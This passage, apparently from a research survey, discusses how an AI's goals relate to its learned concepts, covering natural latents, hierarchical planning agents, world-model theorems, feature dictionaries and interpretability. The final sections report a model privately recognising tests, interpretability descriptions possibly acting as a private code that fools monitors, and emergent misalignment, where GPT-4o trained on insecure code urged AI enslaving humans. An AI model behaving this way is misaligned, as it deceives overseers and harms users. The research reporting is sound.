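This matters for an agent that changes its mind, since 50 bits of evidence would be enough to turn Alice's view into Bob's. A latent that was natural before an experiment may not be natural afterwards, in which case a goal defined by it loses its guarantee. The essay partly fixes this by constructing the latents differently, so that the two agents agree much more closely on what each value of a latent implies about the channel. The researchers later proved a general bound for this construction, but it gets worse as the number of variables grows, and they call it mediocre. One commenter thought a sensible agent would avoid the problem by keeping two sets of concepts, one for each hypothesis, until it knew which was right.

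The agents must also agree on how to divide what they observe into parts. Whether a concept qualifies often depends on this division.

### Soares's objections

In 2023 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a critical review of Wentworth's earlier theorems, though he shared the hope behind them. To predict the speed of one particle in a gas after a long time, one can either simulate every collision or use the gas's average energy, and there is very little in between. Even a superintelligence would therefore need the concept of energy. If windows and trees were like energy in this respect, people could expect very different minds to have concepts of them too.

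But the theorem Soares examined held only for infinitely many variables, and the world contains finitely many windows. Later work largely answers this objection. The theorem about Alice and Bob needs only two observables. An essay on the mathematics, also called *Natural Latents*, presents good handling of approximation as a major piece that was missing before.

Soares's other complaints are harder to answer. One was that a related theorem assumed that a short summary of the data exists, when the interesting question was why such summaries exist so often. Wentworth and Lorell now show that a natural latent exists exactly when some fact is certain to come out the same in both parts of the data and the parts are otherwise independent. Their result does not show that this condition is often met.

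Soares also suspected that defining "window" by what other windows have in common is circular, since one must already know which things are windows. Wentworth replies that two quantities can each be defined in terms of the other and still have definite values, as in a pair of simultaneous equations. A computer can sort animals into clusters this way, by describing a typical member of each cluster, using those descriptions to redraw the clusters, and repeating. This removes the circularity, but someone still has to choose which properties the computer compares.

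Soares expected that any definition loose enough to include windows would also include many other concepts, and that a mind's design and training would determine which of them it used. The theorems can't settle whether different systems converge on the same concepts, so this has to be tested by experiment. Wentworth and Lorell point to measured similarities between neural networks as a sign that they do.

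### Information that no single part contains

Redundancy excludes any concept that depends on how the parts fit together. Suppose two musicians each choose one of 12 keys at random, and a listener wants to know whether they are playing in the same key. Hearing only one of them doesn't help, because the chance of a match is 1 in 12 whatever key that musician chose. "In the same key" is a clear goal, but it isn't a natural latent over the two musicians.

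The same difficulty arises for a dog at the level of atoms, since a carbon atom could also come from a cat. Larger samples help, and a fragment of DNA would be enough to tell the two animals apart. Another suggestion is to compare moments instead of places, because every frame of a film of a dog shows a dog. This also works for the musicians if they stay in their keys, because any one bar shows whether the keys match. So the concept may succeed when Alice and Bob divide the performance by time, although it fails when they divide it by player.

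Wentworth acknowledges that requiring every part to reveal the concept is too strict for most everyday concepts, and has described the problem as an active area of research. One idea is to require only that most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms reveal the dog. The simplest version fails because one can construct variables for which every sample of that size reveals the information but no single part does.

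Sam Eisenstat has a related theory, which Demski describes in an introduction called *Condensation*. Like the theory of natural latents, it aims to explain which latent variables an agent ought to posit, but it does so by studying how to organize stored information so that answering a question about some of the variables takes little reading. This approach allows for latents that only some of the variables share.

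### Trying the conditions on friendship

*A Test Suite for Concepts* proposes that researchers work through a fixed list of examples, much as programmers run standard tests on new software. The list runs from balls, oranges and an enclosed gas, through dogs in general and a particular dog called Fido, to monogamy and consciousness. It contains only nouns, and the paper describes it as probably far too short. A reader suggested adding chairs, but doubted that "chair" would qualify, because rocking chairs and airline seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them.

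Friendship shows why the harder cases need detailed work. Suppose X₁ is how two people behave towards each other in March and X₂ is how they behave in June. Redundancy is doubtful, because two friends may not meet in March, while two colleagues who dislike each other may have lunch every day. Mediation is doubtful too. If one friend borrows money in March and hasn't repaid it by June, the debt will affect how they behave in both months, so knowing that they are friends doesn't make X₁ and X₂ independent. A latent that made them independent would have to include the debt, so it wouldn't be friendship.

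One could reasonably try using longer periods, or treating friendship as an approximate latent with a large error. But until someone estimates that error, the theorems do not guarantee that an AI with a different model of social life could recover what people mean by "friend".

Honesty may be harder still. A reader of the test-suite essay asked whether a person who sets a poisoned ant trap is being dishonest to the ants. Most people would say no, perhaps because they don't see ants as something they communicate with. The reader worried that a superintelligence might see humans the same way. Another reader thought the word "honesty" contains a judgement that the behaviour is good. If so, two agents could agree on every prediction about who says what to whom and still apply the word differently.

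### Translatable concepts and valued ones

A concept can pass every test for translation without anyone wanting it as a goal. Suppose all the plastic strawberries in a crate came from the same mould, which was one of two. Any one strawberry is enough to identify the mould, and once the mould is known, the small flaws in one strawberry give no information about the flaws in the others. The mould is therefore a natural latent, and an AI and a human could agree about it perfectly, but a person who asked for a strawberry on a pedestal doesn't want a plastic one from either mould.

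Critics of natural latents have pointed out that if "good" is a natural concept, then "looks good but is actually bad" is probably natural too, because it helps predict what people will approve of. An engineer who searched a model for well-defined concepts would find both. The theorems don't show how to tell which one a goal has been attached to, and examples in which everything that looks good is good won't help to tell them apart.

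People also value things that can't be translated between levels using any theorem. For example, someone might keep a page of scribble in memory of a friend. Almost everything on the page is detail that can't be recovered from anything else, so an agent that kept only natural latents would remember that there was a piece of paper but not the marks on it.

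## Experiments with agents that plan at several levels

Most theorems about translating a goal start from given descriptions, but robot engineers have to choose or learn a description before a robot can pursue a goal. Since the 1990s, some of them have built agents that set their own goals at more than one level. Their experiments provide evidence about which levels help an agent complete a task, which is a narrower question than which level a goal should refer to.

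### How a hierarchical agent works

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. A hierarchical agent divides this work between parts. The upper part, often called the manager, sets a subgoal every few steps. The lower part, the worker, chooses individual movements and is rewarded for getting close to the subgoal. Many of these agents also have a world model, which may predict one step at a time or jump several steps ahead.

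Dividing the planning between a manager and a worker saves a lot of searching. An agent with four possible moves has 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, plans that are 16 steps long. Suppose a manager instead chooses four subgoals in a row from a list of ten, and the worker searches for a four-step route to each. The manager then has 10,000 sequences to compare, and the worker has 4 × 256 = 1,024 routes.

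In 1992 Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed *feudal reinforcement learning*, an early method for planning at several levels. Higher-level managers reward lower-level workers for following orders, even mistaken ones. In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh described *options*, which are courses of action with their own stopping rules, such as "walk until you reach the door". An agent can choose an option as if it were a single move.

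The feudal rule makes the worker's job easier because the worker can ignore the overall task. But the rule also removes the link between stairs and houses that Demski and Garrabrant wanted to keep, since a worker rewarded only for stairs will build them whether or not they lead anywhere.

A hierarchy can change both how far ahead an agent plans and the terms in which it describes its goal. Only the second concerns the level at which the goal is defined, and most experiments do not separate the two.

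### Distance to a picture

A convenient way to give a robot a goal is to show it a picture of the finished job. The robot then needs to measure how far the current scene is from that picture, and comparing pixels works badly. For example, a camera might see a row of ten pixels, all black except for one white puck, and the goal picture might show the puck at the right-hand end. Whether the puck is one place from that end or at the far left, the scene differs from the goal in exactly two pixels, so the robot gets no credit for pushing the puck most of the way.

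Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, defined a robot's goals using a learned description of images. They trained a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each picture into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the picture from the list. The robot's reward was minus the distance between the lists for the current view and the goal. In a simulated puck-pushing task where only the reward was changed, the robot learned faster with this learned distance than with pixel distance.

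In 15 attempts on a real robot arm, the method left the puck an average of 4.5 cm from its target, compared with 14.9 cm for an earlier method that used pixels. The two methods differed in ways other than the reward, including how they reused past experience, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reward alone.

In a simulated task with two pucks, agents learned better when rewarded by the learned distance than by the pucks' true positions. Nair and colleagues think the position-based reward probably trapped the agent in arrangements where any small move would lower its reward. The experimenters still scored the results by the true positions, which define success better than the learned distance does.

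Measuring distance to a goal in a compressed description of an image does not always work better than measuring it in pixels. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018) reports a test in which an agent had to arrange a rope of pearls into a given shape. The median error was 0.54 with pixel distance and 0.59 with distance in an autoencoder's description, a difference well within the spread of the results. It fell to 0.27 when the agent inferred the goal from a few example images of success, which supplied information about the features that determine whether the task is done. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce the image, so its training does not favour those features.

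### What a choice of goals can cost

A manager that can set only certain kinds of goal may be unable to get the best behaviour out of its worker. For example, if its only goals are "warm" and "cold", and the worker always warms the room by shutting the window, the manager cannot get a warm room with fresh air.

Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, proved a limit on this loss. In the simplest case, the manager sets a new goal at every step. Suppose that for every action the agent could take, there is some goal that makes the worker produce almost the same result, so that the probabilities of what happens next differ by at most ε. Then the agent's total expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most

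2γRε / (1 − γ)²

where R is the size of the largest reward and γ is the discount per step. If rewards run from −1 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the loss with γ = 0.9 is at most 1.8, on a scale where the best and worst plans can differ by 20. With γ = 0.99 the limit is 198 out of 200, which is almost no guarantee. It improves to about 21 out of 200 if the manager sets a goal only every ten steps and ε measures the mismatch over all ten.

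The limit holds for any task with rewards of that size, so a goal vocabulary with a small ε is safe for many purposes. But the limit doesn't require the goals to mean anything. Nachum and colleagues treat a goal as a label that triggers a behaviour in the worker, not as a state for the worker to reach. A worker that heated the room when told "cold" and cooled it when told "warm" would not reduce the reward, provided the manager had learned to use the words that way.

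They turned the theory into a training method and tested it on a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. In one task, the ant walked through a U-shaped corridor. The method learned a two-number description that closely matched the ant's position on a map, even when the ant's input showed its position only as a small overhead image. Outside the simplest tasks, this was the only learned description that let an agent perform nearly as well as one whose goals were map positions from the start. The alternatives included a variational autoencoder, the kind of network that had worked for Nair and colleagues.

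In another task, the ant had to push a block through the corridor, and the learned description came to depend more on the block's position than on the ant's. The training method never used the task reward directly, so the task could affect the description only through the experience the ant collected while pursuing it. An agent with a different task might therefore have learned different goals in the same room.

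### Director's goals

In *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) built an agent called Director that sets goals inside its world model. The model summarizes what the camera has shown so far as 1,024 numbers. Choosing that many numbers is hard, so a second network compresses them into a code with eight positions and eight options for each, which allows about 16.8 million codes. Every eight steps, the manager, which sets the goals, picks a code, and the agent expands it back into 1,024 numbers. The worker, which chooses the actions, earns reward for making the world model's current summary resemble this goal. Only the manager receives the task reward, along with a small bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

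Hafner and colleagues tested Director in four mazes, where an ant with a forward-facing camera earned reward only while touching a target. Director learned to reach the target in all four. A comparable agent without a hierarchy solved only the smallest maze, and another, with a bonus for exploring, often flipped the ant onto its back. In a second test, the agent earned reward only after stepping on every coloured pad in the right order. Of the three agents, only Director learned the order with six pads.

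The hierarchy hurt performance on ordinary tasks that need little long-term planning. Director learned many of them from subgoals alone, but it matched the agent without a hierarchy only when the worker also received some of the task reward. Hafner and colleagues suggest that a manager may be too coarse to specify details the task needs.

Rewarding the worker based on the ordinary distance between the current numbers and the goal numbers worked much worse than using measures based on multiplying them together. Hafner and colleagues think this is because multiplication lets the manager leave some features unspecified by setting their numbers to zero. Ordinary distance forces every goal to specify every feature, much as the goal of having all four molecules fast specified more than a warm room required.

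People can look at Director's goals because the world model can turn them from numbers back into pictures. For a walking robot, the manager chose a forward-leaning pose with the floor pattern shifting beneath it, and left the leg movements to the worker. In the video game Pong, it chose a picture with a higher number on the score display, which the worker achieved by beating its opponent. In another game, the goal was the animation that plays when the agent collects a reward and jumps to a new place.

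The last two goals resemble a thermometer reading. They worked because the worker had no way to change the display or start the animation without playing well. If it had found a way, it would have earned its full reward, and only the manager would have missed the task reward.

### LeCun's stacked models

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed an agent with a stack of predictive models, each of which predicts further ahead and in less detail than the one below. For example, a driver can predict a car's exact path for the next few seconds. The path over the next hour depends on traffic lights and other drivers, but the driver can still predict roughly when the car will arrive.

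LeCun's models predict a learned description of the future instead of future pixels. This design is called a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. Such a model can follow a moving object without predicting the position of every blade of grass behind it. The proposal also includes a module that computes the agent's discomfort from the state its model describes. LeCun wanted designers to set this module by hand and the agent never to alter it. But the module's input is a description the agent learns, so the designers would still have to find out what that input meant.

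Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested part of the idea in *V-JEPA 2*. They trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict a description of hidden parts of each clip. They then froze this network and trained a second one, on less than 62 hours of robot video, to predict how the description changes when a robot arm moves. Given a picture of the goal, the system searches for arm movements whose predicted result has a description close to the picture's. It could grasp and move unfamiliar objects in two laboratories where it had not been trained. However, it planned at only one level, and people had to supply the subgoals for harder tasks.

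### A second time scale

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) replaces those people with an upper model that looks up to several seconds ahead and proposes the subgoals itself. Both models use the same learned description. Adding the upper model to V-JEPA 2 and two other systems gave these success rates:

| Task | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Real arm: pick up a cup and place it | 0% | 70% |
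| Real arm: pick up a box and place it | 0% | 60% |
| Real arm: open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |
| Simulation: push a T-shaped block, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Simulation: cross a large unfamiliar maze | 44% | 83% |

The single-level arm failed with the cup because the task begins with a move that makes the scene look less like the goal picture. The upper model also predicted more accurately beyond a second and a half, because it got there in a single jump, while the lower model's small errors had built up by then. The lower model was more accurate up to about one second ahead.

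These large gains come from planning at two time scales. The manager and the worker describe the world in the same terms, so the experiment doesn't show whether a higher-level description makes a better goal. The paper also reports on robots that took instructions in words instead of pictures. The best of them placed the cup 68% of the time and the box 36%. It was trained differently and on far more data, so the difference in success rates can't be attributed to the form of the goal.

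A second level can also make an agent worse. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added one to LeWorldModel, a smaller model, without changing its existing parts. With the T-shaped block and a goal 50 steps away, the success rate fell from 52.7% to 38.7%. The worker succeeded 73.3% of the time when its subgoals came from recordings of successful attempts, so it was not the main cause of the drop.

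The problem was the manager's choice of subgoals. Caselli and colleagues compared the manager's two-stage plans with the recorded actions. The upper model predicted that the plans would end much closer to the goal than the recorded actions would. But the halfway points of the plans were about four times as far from the true path as the model's predictions for the recorded actions. The manager had found imaginary moves that led to the goal in the model through situations the worker could not reach. When turned into pictures, these subgoals were blurred and showed no clear arrangement of the block.

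A point in a learned description may not correspond to anything in the world. Caselli and colleagues reduced this problem by making the manager search near moves that had occurred in training. Success rose to 64.0% when the agent also kept to its first sequence of subgoals instead of constantly replanning. With goals 75 steps away, constant replanning worked better, succeeding 32.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% for keeping to the first sequence.

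### Separate descriptions for separate levels

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the choice of level. Each level of its agent learns its own description and predicts twice as far ahead as the level below. Training favours descriptions that are easy to predict, so a level tends to drop whatever changes too erratically to predict over its time span. In an ant maze, the higher levels kept the ant's position but lost the pose of its legs. In another environment, they kept the agent but lost a dot that sometimes jumped to a random place.

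In the ant maze, a single-level agent succeeded 18% of the time and a three-level agent 73%. The three-level agent also did nearly twice as well as an agent that planned at three time scales but used the same description at each. So the separate descriptions improved performance beyond what the longer time scales did alone.

Zhang and colleagues then isolated the goal. They made the agent plan with its lowest-level model alone and changed only the description in which it measured distance to the goal. The first row below gives the result for whichever higher level worked best:

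| How the agent planned | Two-level agent | Three-level agent | Four-level agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest level only, distance measured at a higher level | 31.3% | 22.0% | 26.7% |
| All levels together | 39.3% | 73.3% | 63.3% |

In every case, at least one higher-level measure beat the agent's lowest-level measure. At the lowest level, almost every part of the maze was about equally far from the goal, the same difficulty as with the row of pixels. At higher levels, the distance grew steadily along the corridors. But the gain was modest, and the three-level agent's 22.0% is barely distinguishable from the 18% of a separate single-level agent. Most of the three-level agent's success came from using the higher-level descriptions to set subgoals.

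The benefit also depended on the task. When the agent had to push a block or pick up a cube, everything relevant changed at similar speeds, so the higher levels discarded little information and measuring the goal there gave no clear advantage.

When trained on videos of real robots in many different rooms, the network learned to describe the room and leave out the robot, and its planning score fell to zero. This happened because the background stays the same throughout a clip and is easy to predict, while the arm's movements are not. Zhang and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a second training task, in which the network had to infer what the robot had done between two successive descriptions. To do this, the descriptions had to include whatever the robot's actions affect.

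The first rule keeps what is slow and predictable, and the second keeps what the agent can influence. Neither picks out what people value. In the maze, someone worried about an injury to the ant's leg would need detail that the higher levels discard, so an agent that could only express goals at those levels could not share that person's goal.

People can also supply the higher level themselves. Anthony GX-Chen, Kenneth Marino and Rob Fergus gave an agent a translation from raw observations into a list of items and their attributes (*Efficient Exploration and Discriminative World Model Learning with an Object-Centric Abstraction*, ICLR 2025). The agent learned to predict which attributes it could change, explored by trying changes it had rarely made, and then planned how to reach any state it had discovered. In simple crafting and dungeon games, it learned much more efficiently than agents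 without the translation. The item descriptions are closer than raw observations to how people state goals, but the agent did not have to discover or revise them.

### Goals when the model is relearned

None of these results shows what happens to a goal when an agent replaces its world model. Several of the experiments could not have tested this. V-JEPA 2's visual network was frozen before the robot learned to plan, and Caselli and colleagues also froze theirs, so a given picture always had the same description.

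Nair and colleagues kept retraining their autoencoder on new pictures, so their model changed during learning. Their agent stored some of its practice goals as lists of numbers, and after retraining, the same list could stand for a different position of the puck. Retraining improved the agent's performance, but performance on new goal pictures doesn't show whether an old list kept its meaning. Director's model also changed during learning, because all its parts were trained together. Its subgoals last only eight steps, and the reward for the overall task comes from outside the model, so Director could still work even if the meanings of its subgoals shifted considerably.

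*Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024) directly addresses drift. If the description changes while the worker is learning, a movement that once earned reward may stop earning it. The paper's method keeps a range of possible descriptions instead of committing to one, and produces more stable subgoals. Agents trained this way learned faster, and their workers could reuse skills in new tasks. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether goals keep their meaning, but it covers only gradual changes within one kind of model and measures stability by how much it helps learning.

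A goal defined by a picture can change when the agent's model undergoes a larger change, because the model determines which parts of the picture count. The new model can describe the same picture afresh, much as engineers can weigh a spacecraft whichever theory of mechanics they accept, but the picture includes many details that are not part of the goal. Suppose an agent's old model describes a goal picture by the position of a robot arm, while its new one, trained on more varied rooms, describes it by the wallpaper. An agent that matches descriptions would now treat the goal as reached wherever the arm was, provided it was in the right room. The robot videos show that training can produce a model like the new one.

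A direct test would be to give an agent a goal, retrain its model on different data or with a different design, and then check its behaviour in situations where possible readings of the goal would lead to different actions. For the ant, one such situation could be a maze in which the target has moved but the walls around its old position look the same.

### Capable agents must contain a world model

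Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a sufficiently varied set of goals must have a world model, even if it learned its habits by trial and error. Anyone who observes how such an agent responds to different goals can work out the probabilities that govern its environment.

A tester offers the agent a series of choices. Suppose that lighting a stove warms a room with an unknown probability P. The tester tells the agent either to press a red button and then have the stove warm the room at most *k* times in 100 attempts, or to press a blue button and then have it warm the room more than *k* times. A competent agent presses blue when *k* is low and red when it is high. If it switches at about 70, then P is about 0.7. The agent's choices reveal this number even if the agent never represented it explicitly.

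The theorem covers goals with up to *n* stages. If the agent's chance of reaching each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, the tester's estimate of P is wrong by at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.1 with 51 stages and 0.05 with 201. For an agent that does only half as well as possible, the error is at most about 0.07 with 201 stages. These bounds do not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any of these probabilities from the choices of a perfect agent of that kind.

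Another experiment applied the method to a trained agent in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

The tester sets the level of description of the recovered model. The theorem starts with a fixed list of states, defines the goals in terms of those states, and recovers the probabilities of moving between them. An agent that can reach many goals about molecules must therefore contain a model of molecules, but if all its goals concern larger things, the proof guarantees a model only of those things. Each state must also contain everything needed to predict the next one, and "warm" and "cold" do not meet this requirement in the room with the cold window.

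The tester also has to know what the agent takes each goal to mean, because the method of Richens and colleagues infers the agent's model from its behaviour and its goal. They point out that this complements planning, which derives behaviour from a goal and a model, and other methods that infer a goal from behaviour and a model. Suppose an agent takes "warm" to mean a high thermometer reading. A tester who assumes it means warm air will mistake what the agent knows about thermometers for knowledge about rooms.

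Other theorems assume different abilities and establish different knowledge. Earlier work by Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent able to adapt to many changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. The 2025 theorem requires less knowledge, because an agent can be perfect at reaching goals in one environment without knowing which of two simultaneous changes caused the other. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that aren't told their task or environment and have to work them out from experience, so any knowledge of the world must be in their memory.

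The 2025 proof covers only environments that the agent observes completely. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an equally capable agent would have to learn about latent variables if it observed only part of its environment. Comfort, friendship and a distant cousin's happiness are all latent, so the theorem does not guarantee that a capable agent has a model of them.

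## Experiments on what language models represent and what training changes

No theorem guarantees that a capable agent contains a variable for comfort or friendship, but researchers can look for such variables in existing systems. Much of this research concerns *language models*, neural networks that learn by predicting the next piece of a text. Companies then train them further to act as assistants. If a language model has a stable concept of friendship, a goal could refer to it, but training might instead attach the goal to something else that fits the same examples.

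### Whether different networks describe the world alike

Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a single statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. The shadows correspond to the pictures and texts that networks learn from.

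A network turns each input into a list of numbers, and two inputs are neighbours if their lists are close. To compare two networks, one can find a photograph's ten nearest neighbours in each network and count how many the networks share. If they share seven, the photograph's score is 0.7. Using a measure of this kind, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks agreed with each other more than the weak ones did.

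Huh and colleagues also compared models trained only on images with models trained only on text, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its nearest neighbours for each caption matched a vision model's nearest neighbours for the corresponding picture. The scores rose only to about 0.16 out of 1. With 1,000 pictures and ten neighbours each, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01, so the agreement is not chance, but most of the neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining difference is noise or real disagreement.

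The argument for convergence concerns networks that learn which things occur together. Suppose umbrellas appear in 10% of scenes and rain in 20%. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in 2% of scenes. If they appear together in 8%, four times as many, the network should give the pair a similarity of log₂ 4 = 2. A network trained only on photographs and one trained only on descriptions will both give the pair a similarity of 2, provided that each scene has exactly one photograph and one description, and no two scenes share either.

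Real captions don't meet this condition. "A dog on a beach" fits millions of photographs, so the caption is a coarse-graining of the picture. Huh and colleagues tested the effect by having a language model shorten detailed captions, and found that the two kinds of network agreed better when the captions were fuller. They also acknowledge that some information exists in only one medium. It is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Their best examples of agreement are things like colours. Image statistics and networks trained on text both arrange colours roughly as human vision does. Many human goals concern promises and rights, for which this evidence is much weaker.

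A later paper, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), reports that there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to, and that different measures of similarity give inconsistent results. It also asks how much the similarity score depends on a network's depth and width and on the data used for the comparison. Until someone separates these effects, a rising score could be partly due to networks getting larger, not to their representing the world better.

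One critic of the hypothesis accepts that networks are converging but attributes this to human selection of their training data. The photographs, text and code all come from people, who chose what to record and built the instruments that recorded it. Adding satellite images and medical scans would widen the sample but not remove the selection. On this view, networks converge on the statistics of the world at human scale, and a system trained on very different data might learn other concepts. Huh and colleagues accept part of this. They say that systems built for one narrow purpose might not converge, and that researchers' preference for human-like systems may have made models more alike.

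The critic's version would be good enough for many goals. Strawberries and friends are part of the human-scale world, so a network trained on human data is likely to represent them. The difference matters for an AI that later learns mainly from its own experiments, because its concepts could then drift from the ones used to define its goal.

### No fixed list of features

Even if different networks represent the same pictures as similar, a designer who wants to attach a goal to honesty has to find how honesty is represented in a network's internal activity. A common tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few items from a long list, whose length the researcher chooses. Each item, or feature, tends to become active on a recognizable kind of text, such as mentions of Albert Einstein. Some researchers hoped that a long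 enough list would contain the model's true features, a unique and complete set that could not be broken down further.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They used eight autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with lists of 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2, a small Google model. They added features from a longer list to a shorter one. If the shorter list then reproduced the model's activity more accurately, it had been missing something. In the list of 1,536 features, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the list of 768.

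Longer lists of features capture more, but their features are not simpler. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A list of six features, one for each colour and each shape, would use two of them to describe a blue square. A list of nine, one for each combination, would use only one. Autoencoder training rewards descriptions that use few features at a time, so it favours the longer list, even though it adds no information.

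To test whether real features are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on 49,152 features, describing each in terms of 2,304 more basic ones. It broke the Einstein feature down into features for scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of the parts, another language model picked the original feature out of five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the basic features accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the originals.

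Leask and colleagues conclude that no length of feature list suits every purpose, and advise researchers to try several. For some goals, the choice doesn't matter. A utility function that counts blue squares can use one feature from the longer list or two from the shorter one and get the same total. The choice is harder when a designer has only the word "honesty" to go on. If one list has a single feature for honesty, and a longer one has separate features for keeping promises and avoiding white lies, the autoencoders don't show which of these the designer meant.

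Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the search for a list of features was unnecessary because a network's own neurons are already readable. Researchers had turned to autoencoders because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as a well-known neuron in an early image model that became active for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes most such cases to flaws in the design of early networks and to weak tools for studying them. Almost none of the neurons in that early model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in a model with later design improvements and the same size and training data.

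Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, a designer would at least know where in a given network to look. But a readable neuron may not cover exactly the same cases as a human concept, and another network's neurons could be just as readable but divide the same subject differently.

### Orbits without gravity

A model can also predict accurately using the wrong concepts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would go. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

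Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits accurately, by fitting ellipses to them, decades before Isaac Newton explained them by a force:

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. To test whether the network had learned this law, Vafa and colleagues gave it a sample of true forces and trained it to predict the rest. A network that already represented masses and distances should learn this easily, but the predictions of the network they tested were poor.

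They then had a computer search for a simple formula that fitted the network's predicted forces. It found a different formula for each of five groups of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. In one group the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when they ran it on forces from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

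The researchers found a clue to what such networks learn instead in experiments with the board game Othello. Networks trained on millions of games nearly always predicted legal moves. But two different board positions can allow the same moves, and the networks tended to treat such positions alike when learning a new task. One common type of network scored 0.62 at telling different positions apart after it had learned to predict Othello moves, compared with 0.84 for the same design with no previous training. Its score for treating identical positions alike hardly changed.

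Predicting the next move in Othello requires only the set of legal moves, so training had merged boards that shared the same legal moves but differed in other ways. This leaves the network poorly prepared for the goal of having more black discs than white. Similarly, in the example of the room with the cold window, grouping the arrangements of molecules lost no information that mattered to an agent rewarded for warmth, but the same groups were useless to an agent rewarded for the speed of molecule 1.

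Earlier researchers had trained simple programs to read the whole board from an Othello network's internal activity. Both results can be true, because the activity may contain enough information to reconstruct the board even if the network relies on something else when it learns a new task. So finding the concept "strawberry" in an AI's activity doesn't show that the AI would use it to extend its goal to new cases.

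The orbit network was trained only on coordinates and was tiny compared with today's leading models. A language model trained on physics textbooks can state Newton's law, so its concepts of force may be much better. The cause of the failure was also unclear, as *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) points out. Its subtitle attributes what networks learn to their "inductive biases", the assumptions that lead a network to prefer one pattern over another when both fit the data. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that did recover the law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion, so people had supplied part of the right description in advance.

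### Translating activity into text

A team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, worked for years towards a complete account of how such models function by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why the team has moved away from this aim. The full account has proved difficult to obtain, and the company needs tools that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier.

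Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model. One copy turns the numbers that make up the model's internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the recovered numbers are close to the originals. Applied to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model's activity represented a situation as a test although its written output did not mention this. The researchers confirmed such findings by other methods.

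This approach starts from the level of description that people use. A sentence such as "the user is probably a nurse" is useful whether the model stores the information in one feature or in 50, so nobody has to find the correct list of features first. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or understandable. A description could help to recover the numbers by using words as a private code, and it could omit anything people have no words for. The method is therefore not guaranteed to produce the direct translator that Christiano and colleagues wanted for the SmartVault. Lindsey reports that such tools are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic uses, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

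### What a model learns from insecure code

Retraining a model is another way to find out which description its behavior depends on. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the model a selected set of questions on other subjects. About 20% of its answers were malicious, such as dangerous advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

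In a comparison experiment, the assistant supplied identical code, but the user had asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. A model trained on these examples gave almost no malicious answers. Because only the conversation around the code had changed, the effect must have depended on a description such as "the assistant is secretly harming the user", which involves people and intentions as well as programs.

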